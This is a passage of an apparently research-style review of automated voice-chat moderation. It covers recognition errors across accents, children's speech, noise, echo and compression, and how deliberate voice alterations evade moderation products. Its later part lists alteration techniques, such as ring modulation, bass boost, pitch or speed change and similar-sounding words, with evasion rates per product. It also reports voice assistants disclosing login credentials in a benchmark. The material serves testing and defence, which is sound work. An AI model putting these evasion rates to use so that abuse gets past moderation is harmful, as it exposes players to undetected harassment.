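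Newer recognisers have not reliably closed the gap between accents either. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two sets. In one set, the error rate on the hardest accent was 65 points higher for Meta's MMS than for a version of Whisper, the previous model in the series. These models come from different companies, so no single product deteriorated that much, but a platform could make that switch when changing supplier.

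Developers can overlook such losses because their benchmarks rarely test for them. Metzger's team counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' own reports, and 12 of them gave some consideration to accent diversity. Good benchmark scores may also come partly from memorised test material. When Ayllon and colleagues silenced names and numbers in recordings from a popular benchmark, some recognisers still output the missing words. Most of the 11 models in that audit showed at least one sign of tuning to the benchmark.

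Speech recognition systems can make far more errors on accented speech than on a clean benchmark. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper Large has an error rate of about 38% on Nepali-accented English, compared with 3% on clean audiobook recordings. The recordings and the scoring also differed, so accent doesn't account for the whole increase.

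Broad accent labels can also hide large differences. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), average error rates were as low as 12% to 18% on Kenyan and Ugandan English, but two or three times as high on West and North African accents. Conversation was harder than reading aloud. A test with a single "African" category, filled mostly with Kenyans reading sentences, would largely miss the higher error rates on other accents and in conversation.

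### False flags on correct transcripts

Even a perfect transcript can lead to a false flag. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2019 research on text classifiers, including a finding that models could label tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all of them showed a bias in the same direction. The people who label the data are part of the cause. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These results are for text, but a transcript-based system applies the same kind of classifier to speech.

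Classifiers can also wrongly flag speech as toxic just because it mentions a group. For example, they might flag a speaker who says that a historical figure killed many Jews. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested for this error on 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox. They recorded whether each clip was toxic and which groups it mentioned, and corrected the 21% of transcripts that contained mistakes.

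The team compared four systems: a word list, a text-only neural network called Detoxify, and two versions of the MuTox classifier. Both versions were trained on speech and text, but one took a clip's audio as input and the other took only a transcript. The team tuned the classifiers' thresholds to give them similar precision.

When a clip mentioned a group, the false positive rate rose for the word list and the transcript-only MuTox but fell for Detoxify and the MuTox version with sound. However, both MuTox versions flagged harmless clips more often when they mentioned Black people, and even more often when they mentioned white people, so adding sound did not remove every bias.

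Sound therefore reduced false positives within the MuTox pair, but Detoxify had a low false positive rate without it. The MuTox version with sound also had the lowest F1 score of the four, so it made few false flags but was weaker at detection overall.

Bell's team then repeated the test with the corrected transcripts. The classifiers' overall scores improved slightly, but their false positive rates on clips that mentioned groups barely changed. The researchers concluded that better classifiers would reduce this bias more than better transcription would. That conclusion applies only to the groups that speakers mention. The annotations don't record the speakers' accents, so the study can't show whether better transcription would help accented speakers.

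A speaker's mood affects transcription as well. The ten best recognisers that Ayllon and colleagues tested all made more errors on joyful or excited speech than on angry or fearful speech. For ElevenLabs Scribe, the error rates were 7.81% and 4.15%, respectively. A text classifier may therefore receive a worse transcript of friends joking than of a real outburst, without some of the words that would have shown they were joking.

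### Differences between languages

Roblox publishes recall and precision for each language its 2026 model supports, at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of harmless clips in that language. The last column below, calculated from the published recall, shows what precision would be if violations made up about 3% of clips in every test set, as they apparently did in the English one.

| Language | Recall | Published precision | Precision at the English prevalence |
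|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 71% |
| Thai | 69.6% | 92.7% | 69% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 69% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% | 66% |
| Japanese | 49.5% | 58.3% | 61% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 55% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 49% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 49% |

The model misses 62% of violations in Russian and 32% in English. Its published precision is still much higher for Russian, because violations were far more common in the Russian test set. In 12 of the 30 languages, the model catches fewer than 40% of violations.

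When the false positive rate is fixed, people who break no rules face about the same risk of a false flag in every language, but the system misses more abuse in some languages than in others. Moderators would also notice a difference, because if abuse were equally common in Czech and English, about half of the Czech flags would be false, compared with under a third of the English ones.

It is harder to explain why results are so much worse for Czech than for Polish, a closely related language. The two languages may differ in the amount of training speech or in the difficulty of their test sets. A test set with more profanity and less bullying would be easier. Roblox does not publish the number of test clips or the mix of violations for each language.

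The 1% is also an average over everyone who speaks a language. Suppose a tenth of English speakers share an accent, and the system flags 5% of their harmless clips but 0.56% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1%, but speakers with that accent get about nine times as many false flags per harmless clip. Roblox reports no results by accent, so a gap like this could exist without showing in its figures.

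Dialects raise the same problem in other languages. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) contains ten hours of speech in each of six Chinese dialects, including Cantonese, and reports that they remain very hard to recognise, especially those furthest from Mandarin. Roblox's single recall figure for Chinese, 61.1%, does not show how well its model handles these dialects.

An accent can lead a system to identify the wrong language. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) found that when software misidentified non-native English, it tended to choose the speaker's first language or a related one. A platform that picked its moderation threshold by detected language might therefore apply the Czech threshold to a Czech player speaking English. The researchers largely corrected the confusion without retraining the model, by adjusting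 its internal representation of the sound.

### Children's voices

Children's speech is harder to recognise than adults', though how much harder depends on the recording. In *ChildVox* (2026), the best recogniser had an error rate of 14.8% on children talking with a tutoring program and 40.2% on recordings of autism assessments. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) also used assessment recordings and found markedly higher error for children than for adults in the same sessions. The severity of a child's autism symptoms mattered more than whether the child was under or over eight.

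Error rates also depend on where the speech is recorded. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five in one set of recordings. In recordings from American homes, the rates were 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, and were highest for the youngest children. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert more words than the child spoke. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 66% for Arabic-speaking children.

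Many of the children in these speech recognition tests are too young for voice chat, but *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) includes a group aged 11 to 15. Children aged four to seven were generally the hardest to transcribe, but Whisper did worse on the 11-to-15 group than on children aged eight to ten. Increasing model size improved accuracy only up to about a billion parameters.

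These studies all measure transcription, and a moderation system trained on young players' voice chat could do better than their results suggest. Roblox trains on its own voice chat but publishes no recall or false positive rate by age, so outsiders can't check whether its system does better. A child's voice also affects what counts as a violation, since a sexual remark to a child is much more serious than the same remark between adults.

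### Varied voices in tests of assistants

One way to isolate the effect of a voice is to keep the words fixed and change only the delivery. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with voice assistants, presenting the same requests as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise. It tests how the assistants respond, not whether a moderation system would detect a violation.

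In one task, the assistants had to avoid disclosing private details such as login credentials. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of cases with text, 77.7% with clean audio and 81.2% with varied audio. Across all eight model versions, switching from clean to varied audio changed the rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. But when the researchers tried to persuade the assistants to break their safety rules, text produced more unsafe answers than speech.

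The small effect of varied audio is only weak evidence that accents don't matter, because the team discarded any synthetic clip on which Whisper's word error rate was above 5%. This removed the speech that is hardest for recognisers to transcribe.

Another VoxSafeBench test checked whether audio-language models would treat one of two people as more likely to be a criminal without good reason. Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 90.1% of the English cases when the audio described the people's backgrounds in words, but in only 27.9% when two speakers gave identical accounts and differed only in how they sounded. Some of the other answers may have been guesses rather than prejudice. But if a platform uses an audio-language model as a judge, the model can be biased by an accent that a transcript would have removed.

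### Put-on and synthetic accents

Someone who notices that a system often misses speech in a certain accent may also imitate that accent to evade moderation, as long as teammates still understand. The accent benchmarks measure people's own accents, so they give only a rough idea of how well this would work. An imitator may exaggerate some features and miss others, and needs the system to fail only on the words that break a rule. The metamorphic tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues include clips altered to sound accented, but an altered clip is not the same as a person putting on an accent.

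Treating an accent as suspicious would punish everyone who speaks that way naturally. The safer defence is to recognise speech in that accent more accurately, which also protects its natural speakers. In some cases a put-on accent is itself the abuse, as when a player mocks how another player talks, and a transcript of the words doesn't capture the mockery.

To measure how well a put-on accent evades moderation, a tester could record the same people saying the same sentences in their own voice and in the accent. Listeners would confirm that the meaning survived, and the tester would then compute the system's error rate on each set of recordings. Natural speakers of the accent should record the sentences too. If the system misses their recordings as often as the imitations, the weakness lies in how it handles the accent, not in anything specific to imitation.

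Synthetic accents are cheaper than recruiting speakers, and they let a tester play one sentence in many accents. But *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic versions may not capture the diversity of real speakers within an accent group. They also tend to leave out a dialect's grammar. A synthetic voice reading "She is happy" in an African American accent still says "is", although omitting that word was the feature that raised error rates more in Mojarad and Tang's study. Synthetic accents can therefore help a developer notice that an update has made a system worse, but measuring how often the system fails real people requires recordings of them in conversation.

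## How do noise, overlapping voices, rooms and transmission change the errors?

A speech moderation system can give different results for two players with the same accent if one wears a headset in a quiet bedroom and the other talks to a laptop across a kitchen. Before speech reaches the server, it picks up echo and noise, loses detail to compression, and sometimes loses whole syllables. Researchers have measured the effects on transcription in detail, but rarely the effects on moderation.

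### Rooms and microphones

A headset microphone is so close to the mouth that direct speech drowns out most of the sound from the room. A microphone several metres away picks up a mixture of direct speech, reflections and background noise, according to *Treble10* (2025), a dataset of simulated room acoustics. The reflections arrive after the direct speech, so each speech sound blurs into the next.

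Testers can add a room's echo to a clean recording without going back to the room. They first record the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone picks up when something in the room makes a single sharp click. The response contains the click followed by a train of later and mostly weaker copies. Digital speech is a long series of samples, each of which acts like a small click, so software gives every sample its own scaled copy of the response and adds the copies up:

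echoed speech(t) = Σ response(τ) × clean speech(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay, and the sum runs over all delays. If the response contained only the direct sound and one half-strength reflection 50 milliseconds later, the result would be the original speech plus a half-strength copy delayed by 50 milliseconds.

Software can also compute the response from a model of the room. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 responses recorded in one office with simulated versions of them. Across 15 leading recognisers, the word error rate averaged 29.0% with the recorded responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. For some less robust recognisers, the two rates differed by up to 12.7 percentage points. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, and one office is a narrow test, but the result supports using simulated rooms when recording in real ones is too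 expensive.

A cheap microphone adds hiss and loses high or low frequencies, and a shout can overload it, which cuts off the peaks of the sound. Overload seems to do little harm to recognition. *Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recognisers on real recordings with this distortion, and all had error rates below 4%. The rates were higher, from 7.7% to 18.5%, when one device recorded speech that another was playing. Uploaded clips are often recorded this way, as is a voice that reaches someone else's microphone through a loudspeaker.

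### Background sound

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of speech with the power of background sound, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Power is the average of the squared samples. At 0 decibels, speech and noise are equally powerful, and each further 10 decibels makes the speech ten times as powerful relative to the noise. To mix a noise recording with speech at a chosen ratio R, a tester multiplies the noise by

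gain = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(R/10)))

The formula takes a square root because multiplying the samples by a number multiplies their power by the square of that number. If the two recordings start with equal power and the tester wants the speech to be 5 decibels above the noise, 10^(5/10) is 3.16 and the gain is √(1/3.16), or about 0.56. The scaled noise then has 32% of the power of the speech.

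Two tests reported at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels may differ in difficulty. Saini and colleagues calculate the ratio only over the moments when the person is talking. If the speaker is silent for half the clip and a tester averages over all of it, the average speech power halves and the calculated ratio drops by 3 decibels, although the sound is the same. The kind of noise also matters. In *Read My Lips* (2026), restaurant babble had to be 0.8 to 1 decibel louder than babble mixed from six talkers to cause the same number of errors in Whisper.

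Error rates rise steeply as the signal-to-noise ratio falls. On speech recorded close to the microphone in a room without echo, the 15 recognisers in Saini and colleagues' benchmark averaged a 4.4% error rate. In simulated furnished rooms, the average was 10.1% at ratios of 14 decibels or more, 20.5% at 8 to 12 decibels, and 41.3% between −2 and 6 decibels. Error rates were one to three points higher when the talker moved around. All 15 recognisers were within two points of each other on the clean speech, so a test on clean recordings would barely have distinguished them, but in the loudest noise their error rates ranged from 28.4% to 57.0%.

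Xie and colleagues' results on NOIZEUS, an older set of noisy sentences, show that the choice of product can matter much more in heavy noise. At 15 decibels, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and ByteDance's Doubao had similar error rates, 2.6% and 2.9%. At 0 decibels, GPT-4o Transcribe reached 62.4% and Doubao 25.8%. The error rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR at 0 decibels ranged from 16% in airport or exhibition hall noise to 29% in car or station noise. Each Qwen3-ASR figure comes from only about 240 words, so the order of the noise types is less certain than the range.

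### Overlapping voices

Background speech is especially difficult for a recogniser because it contains the sounds that the recogniser is trained to transcribe. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) finds that when voices overlap, recognisers tend to capture only one of them. A transcript may therefore omit a quiet insult that overlaps with a loud joke.

The hardest public tests of overlap come from the CHiME challenges, whose fifth and sixth editions used recordings of dinner parties in people's homes. *An Investigation into the Effectiveness of Enhancement in ASR Training and Test* (2019) found that error rose steadily with the amount of overlap in the CHiME-5 recordings. Progress since then has been limited. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of the seventh and eighth challenges, reports error rates above 30% for even the best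 systems on the CHiME-6 recordings.

That figure uses a stricter measure than ordinary word error rate. *Microphone Array Geometry Independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (2025) explains that a system must assign each word to the right speaker and place it within five seconds of the right time, so a correct word assigned to the wrong speaker counts as an error. This suits moderation because a platform that attributes a threat to the wrong person may punish the victim.

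Overlap is less of a problem when the server receives each player's microphone as a separate stream, because the stream shows who is talking. Overlap still occurs when a microphone also picks up a sibling in the same room. Livestreams and uploaded videos often arrive with all the voices already mixed.

### Noise suppression, compression and lost packets

Many voice apps try to remove background noise before sending the sound. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested whether this helps people and speech recognisers identify words. Twenty listeners and seven recognisers transcribed the same recordings: clean speech, noisy speech at −2.5 to 10 decibels, and the same kind of noisy speech processed by each of five noise suppressors. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

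| | Clean | Noisy | After the best suppressor | After the worst suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |

Noise suppression helped QuartzNet, an older and much smaller recogniser, but made the speech harder to understand for people and harder to transcribe for the two modern recognisers. The researchers think this is probably because modern recognisers have trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the artefacts that suppressors leave. The suppressor with the worst word accuracy also scored best on an automatic measure of sound quality, so sound quality is a poor guide to word accuracy. All five suppressors trained on the same research dataset. Commercial ones may do better, but a platform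 can find out only by testing moderation on sound that has passed through its own app.

The app then compresses the speech, which discards detail to save bandwidth, and the network may damage or lose part of what remains. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) studied both effects for emergency radio in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*. They had a synthetic voice read 60 licence plates in the spelling alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo" and so on) and compressed the recordings with either a police radio codec or AMR wideband, a codec for mobile calls. They then corrupted the compressed data in bursts of one to ten bits. Twenty-nine people heard each recording once and typed the plate, and Whisper and Google's speech-to-text service did the same task.

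Longer bursts made the plates harder for people to understand with the police codec but not with AMR wideband. People did better than every configuration of the two recognisers, most clearly with the longest bursts. This was despite the researchers matching each word the software misheard to the closest word in the spelling alphabet, a short list that an ordinary recogniser in voice chat doesn't have.

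Internet calls lose whole packets more often than single bits. Xie and colleagues tested recognisers on real recordings with dropouts and found error rates of 2.6% to 8.8%. Brief gaps therefore seem to cause fewer errors on average than strong noise or echo.

### Cutting the sound into clips

The detector that picks out speech for the recogniser can miss more words than the recogniser itself. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports tests of dictation systems on normal and whispered speech. One system left out 32.2% of whispered words, but only 5.7% after the testers relaxed its speech detector. A version of Whisper that used a speech detector had an error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers, where nearly all the errors were missing words. A moderation system could miss a quiet threat in the same way.

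A relaxed detector also lets through more silence and noise, in which recognisers sometimes output words that nobody said. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* describes Whisper adding text during silences. In Saini and colleagues' noisiest rooms, the two smallest versions of Whisper had error rates of 117% and 137% because they produced repeated phrases and made-up sentences. If a made-up sentence contains abuse, a player could be muted for something they never said.

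Short clips also remove the surrounding words. Those words helped recognisers with accented speech in Al-Ali and colleagues' tests, and they probably help in noise as well.

### Several problems at once

A player in a noisy kitchen with a bad connection has several of these problems at once. Xie and colleagues built a recogniser for such speech, Mega-ASR, and trained it on simulated recordings. The simulation uses eight operations on the signal: adding noise, delayed echo, room reverberation, distortion, a lower sampling rate, filtering, a change of loudness, and stutter, in which short pieces of sound repeat or drop out. The researchers chain these operations into seven effects, listed in the first seven rows of the table below.

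They then combine the effects into 54 scenarios. Distance, an obstacle and strong echo each describe a different path from the mouth to the microphone, so a scenario contains at most one of them. The other four effects can occur with any path or with each other. Seven scenarios contain a single effect, and the other 47 combine two to five. One severity value applies to every effect in a clip, so if a clip with severe echo also has noise, the noise is severe too. Sharing one value makes training easier to control, but it leaves out mixtures such as severe echo with faint noise, as in a tiled bathroom with a quiet fan.

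The team made 2.4 million training clips and discarded those with error rates above 70%. They trained Qwen3-ASR on progressively harder clips, then refined it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several transcripts and learns from their scores. The scoring changes at an error rate of 30%. Below that, most errors are confused words, while above it the model tends to drop or invent large parts of sentences.

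The test set has 5,000 clips in English and Mandarin, of which 1,500 are real recordings. These are the word error rates on the real ones:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o Transcribe | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR | Mega-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7.6% | 13.2% | 16.6% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Distance | 5.1% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Obstacle | 3.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Strong echo | 8.8% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 10.4% | 8.6% |
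| Re-recording | 8.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Electronic distortion | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dropouts | 5.5% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mixed | 8.0% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Mega-ASR does well, but the table doesn't show that combinations are harder. For four of the five models, the mixed recordings caused fewer errors than noise, strong echo or re-recording alone, probably because the mixed clips were milder or easier in other ways. Xie and colleagues claim a relative error reduction of over 30% in such conditions. That holds against Gemini, GPT-4o Transcribe and Whisper. Against Qwen3-ASR, the model they started from, the reduction on real mixed recordings is 17%.

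The simulated clips were often harder than the real ones. Qwen3-ASR's error rate on re-recorded speech was 19.4% in simulation and 9.6% on real recordings. The two sets contain different clips, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap. Still, these rates are a less reliable guide to performance in real use than those from Saini and colleagues' matched office recordings.

VOiCES, an older collection for which researchers played speech and noise through loudspeakers in real rooms, provides better evidence on combinations. *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) reports an error rate of 19.0% at distant microphones even without added noise, and the worst results with babble. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but not on every combination. In one of the rooms, Qwen3-ASR's error rate was 2.7% at a far microphone without noise and 2.8% at a close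 microphone with babble, but 54.0% at a far microphone with babble. Distance weakens the speech but may leave the babble as loud as before, so together they can cause far more errors than either does alone. Mega-ASR lowered the rate only to 45.7%. In another room, the same combination gave Qwen3-ASR an error rate of only 3.1%, so results from one room don't reliably predict results in another.

These results also weaken Xie and colleagues' claim that earlier datasets cover mostly single, mild problems with error rates of 4% to 10%. Their own comparison lists VOiCES as covering five of the seven effects, and the 54.0% error rate is lost in the VOiCES average of 8.9%. The comparison also lists a rate of 22.4% for BERSt, a set of distant, emotional and shouted speech. It leaves out CHiME-5, CHiME-6 and the meeting recordings of the AMI corpus, all of which Saini and colleagues describe as combining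 many problems. Mega-ASR adds a very large training set in which researchers know and control what goes into each combination of problems.

Robust training slightly raised the error rate on clean speech, from 1.62% to 1.78% on clear audiobook recordings. A small classifier that sends clean speech to the original model largely prevented this increase.

### From wrong words to missed violations

These error rates measure transcription accuracy, not how often a moderation system misses prohibited speech. Even research aimed at finding illegal speech often measures transcription. *Novel Speech Recognition Systems Applied to Forensics within Child Exploitation* (2023), for example, compares two recognisers by word error rate. Whisper's average ranged from 11.3% in Spanish to 24.9% in French. An investigator also needs to know whether the recogniser transcribed the incriminating words correctly.

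The effect of recognition errors depends on which words are needed to identify a violation. Suppose a recogniser gets 41.3% of words wrong, the average in Saini and colleagues' noisiest rooms, and errors are independent. It would correctly transcribe the one word that identifies an insult 59% of the time, and both words needed to identify a threat 34% of the time. If either of two words were enough to identify abuse, it would get at least one right 83% of the time. In reality errors cluster, and people may shout the insult and mumble the rest. Still, profanity repeated throughout a clip should be much easier to detect in noise than a threat or a request for a child's address.

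The closest measurements of a final judgement agree with this. In Billa's sentiment test, babble as loud as the speech lowered the transcript-based pipeline's accuracy by only 2.6 points. Sentiment usually shows in several words, so the pipeline can miss some of them and still classify it correctly. In Ivry and Watanabe's dialogues, where harm often depended on very few words, even a nearly perfect transcript made a judge much less sensitive. The AudioGuard paper is among the few that test moderation itself in noise.

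There is almost no public evidence on how noise affects audio classifiers such as Roblox's. They are trained on real voice chat, which includes fans, televisions and bad microphones, so they may work well in noise. But Roblox publishes no results by noise level. Such results would need to include false positives as well as recall, because noise could raise the scores of harmless clips above the threshold.

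### People and machines in noise

An evader needs teammates to understand speech that the system misses, so the gap between human and machine accuracy matters more than either accuracy alone. That gap used to be large. Lippmann (1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear read speech, and that the gap widened in noise.

The gap between human and machine recognition of English in steady noise has largely closed. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared recognisers with native British listeners in artificial noise and pub noise. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares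 Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that modern recognisers range from normal to mildly impaired on a clinical hearing test. In de Oliveira and colleagues' noisy recordings, Parakeet got 95.0% of words right and the listeners got 85.6%, even though the listeners could replay the sound.

People still recognise speech better than Whisper in noisy, echoing rooms. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) measured the signal-to-noise ratio at which listeners and Whisper each recognise half of the words. For German speech in echoing rooms, Whisper needed a ratio at least 5.9 decibels higher, so people could tolerate nearly four times as much noise power. For American English without echo, the researchers estimate that the same model can beat listeners with normal hearing. People also did better than automatic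 speech recognition on Janak and colleagues' damaged radio messages.

Arabic results are less clear. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played 40 sentences over the noise of passengers boarding a plane. As the speech-to-noise ratio fell from 10 to −10 decibels, accuracy fell from 95% to 60% for sighted listeners with normal hearing and from 94% to 55% for Whisper, with no significant difference between the two. In the loudest noise, blind listeners still got 85% of words right, while people with hearing loss who weren't wearing their hearing aids got 25%. The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper's separate figures for questions and commands don't match these averages. The differences between groups suggest that whether people can understand an altered insult depends partly on who is listening.

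*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports a far wider gap. People still got 80% of key words right when noise was as loud as speech, while a recogniser got most words wrong in heavy noise. But the paper had only nine volunteers and took some of its human results from earlier studies.

People and machines can be equally accurate and still miss different words. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* that Whisper matched or beat human listeners on non-native speech, but that its answers diverged from theirs as the noise grew. In Patman and Chodroff's study, listeners tended to write down fragments when unsure, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gaps with wrong words. A moderator may play the recording if the transcript has a gap, but has no reason to if the wrong words form a fluent sentence.

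In de Oliveira and colleagues' test, the small Whisper Base model got 85.4% of noisy words right, and the listeners got 85.6%. If their errors were independent, about 12% of all words would reach the listeners but not the transcript. The real share is probably lower, because the model and the listeners tended to do badly on the same recordings. But someone who repeats a phrase until it gets through needs only some of those words. Teammates who know the speaker and the game can also guess more than a stranger in a listening test.

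## How well do the systems withstand deliberate distortion?

Modulate, the company that makes ToxMod, argues that people can't hide abusive speech from software without also hiding it from their target. In *Winning the toxicity arms race*, Pappas describes text moderation as a contest in which users soon get around every new filter, for example by swapping letters for look-alikes or putting punctuation inside a word. Pappas writes that these tricks have "no real analogue in voice chat", because a mispronounced or interrupted word is as hard for teammates to understand as it is for software. Pappas puts it more bluntly in the slides for *Challenges inhibiting platforms from effective moderation*: "Distorting your speech means nobody can tell you're being hateful."

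The half of the argument about text is well supported. For example, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents how 94 users evaded Roblox's text filter after having messages filtered.

The half about voice is more doubtful. Pappas accepts that voice moderation makes mistakes, but says it makes them "equally for all players", so trolls can't cause more of them. The higher error rates on some accents count against that. Pappas also reports that a few players test ToxMod whenever it launches in a new game, and that Modulate inevitably catches them. But any player who got through would be missing from Modulate's records. In a sponsored interview on Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Spotlight*, Pappas made the milder claim that voice "can be more resilient" than text.

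Pappas's examples are also limited to what speakers can do with their mouths, but speakers can alter their voices with software too. Wang and colleagues presented the main public test of such alterations at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025. Their framework, MTAM, covers five commercial products and one open model, but not ToxMod.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct answer, but sometimes nobody knows the answer, or finding it takes too much work. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 20 degrees can still check that a program gives the same result for 160 degrees, because the two sines are equal. If the results differ, the program has an error, even if the tester can't tell which result is wrong. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the technique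 in 1998, in a report now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020).

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester runs the program on some starting inputs, builds new inputs from them according to the relation, runs the program again, and checks whether the outputs fit the relation.

In moderation, the relation is that an alteration which leaves the meaning intact must also leave the verdict intact. If x is a clip and T(x) is the same clip after alteration T, then

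system(T(x)) = system(x), provided that people would give x and T(x) the same label

Testing every alteration on the same labelled insult saves a lot of labelling. But if a distortion makes the words unintelligible, the test wrongly counts the system's failure to flag them as an error.

The relation should also hold for harmless clips, since a friendly sentence is still friendly with an echo on it. MTAM's main experiment used only violating clips, so a system that flagged everything that sounded odd would have got a perfect error finding rate of 0%, even though it would also flag harmless speech from players with broken microphones.

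### From real clips to test clips

Wang and colleagues began with a pilot study of how people alter audio to get past moderation. They collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, and had 20 annotators judge whether each clip was toxic, whether someone had altered it on purpose, and how. Of these, 1,603 passed the check, with the four platforms about equally represented and English slightly ahead of Chinese. The researchers then grouped the alterations into 14 classes in three families:

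- **Basic changes to the signal:** speed, position between the left and right channels, pitch, added noise or repetition, and volume.
- **Compound effects:** dynamic-range compression (which evens out loud and quiet passages, unlike the data compression used in transmission), ring modulation (which gives a voice a metallic sound), bass boost, tremolo (a trembling effect), distortion, echo and reverb.
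- **Changes to the wording or delivery:** replacing a telling word with one that sounds similar, and breaking up a phrase with pauses and repetition.

The pilot is less realistic than it first appears. Some of its clips were text messages read aloud by a speech synthesiser, so those clips don't show how people alter their own voices. The annotators also had to infer intent from the sound alone. The results don't show how common each alteration was. *MTTM* (2023), an earlier study of text moderation by Wang and several of the same colleagues, did count alterations, and found similar-sounding words in 36% of its real examples. Without such counts for speech, an average over all the alterations gives a rare studio effect the same weight as a common habit.

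The team made the test clips by using a speech synthesiser to convert written sentences from public collections of abusive comments, sexual messages and novels, and spam. They gave each product 100 unaltered clips for each kind of violation, then altered only the clips that the product had caught. They tested Gladia, AssemblyAI and the open model in English, and the Chinese products from Baidu, Nextdata and Tencent in Chinese. In all, the team generated 22,071 altered clips.

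Synthetic speech makes the test easy to repeat but, as in OpenAI's voice tests, less like real conversation. The audio also didn't pass through a headset, room or voice app before reaching the system. An app's noise suppressor might weaken an effect or make it more damaging, and MTAM can't show which.

### Could people still understand the clips?

Three annotators rated 2,000 randomly chosen altered clips, each paired with its original. On a scale from 1 to 5, the altered clips averaged 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for recognisability and 4.07 for realism, meaning how well the alteration matched what real users do. The annotators' ratings agreed closely.

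These ratings are the strongest evidence against Pappas, because they suggest that listeners usually understood the clips. But they are averages over all the alterations, and the alterations that evaded the systems most often may also have been the hardest to understand. If twelve kinds of alteration scored 4.48 for recognisability and a thirteenth scored 2, the average would still be 4.29. Separate ratings for each alteration would show whether the most evasive ones were also the hardest to understand.

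The annotators also had an advantage over a teammate in a game. They heard one clip at a time in shuffled order, but the set included the unaltered version of every distorted clip, so they could have recognised a distorted sentence from having heard the original. A stricter test would play each sentence once, in one version, and ask the listener to write it down.

The realism score is weaker evidence, since annotators can judge what evaders do only from what they have come across themselves.

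### Results by alteration

The table shows error finding rates, calculated here as simple averages across the types of violation tested on each product. The open model is apparently an earlier version of Roblox's audio classifier, which the researchers name when describing the retraining.

| | Gladia | AssemblyAI | Baidu | Nextdata | Tencent | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3% | 2% | 42% | 13% | 45% | 76% |
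| Left-right position | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Pitch | 4% | 2% | 18% | 3% | 53% | 58% |
| Added noise | 5% | 1% | 22% | 6% | 22% | 22% |
| Dynamic-range compression | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Ring modulation | 91% | 75% | 61% | 85% | 99% | 79% |
| Bass boost | 88% | 37% | 31% | 16% | 55% | 98% |
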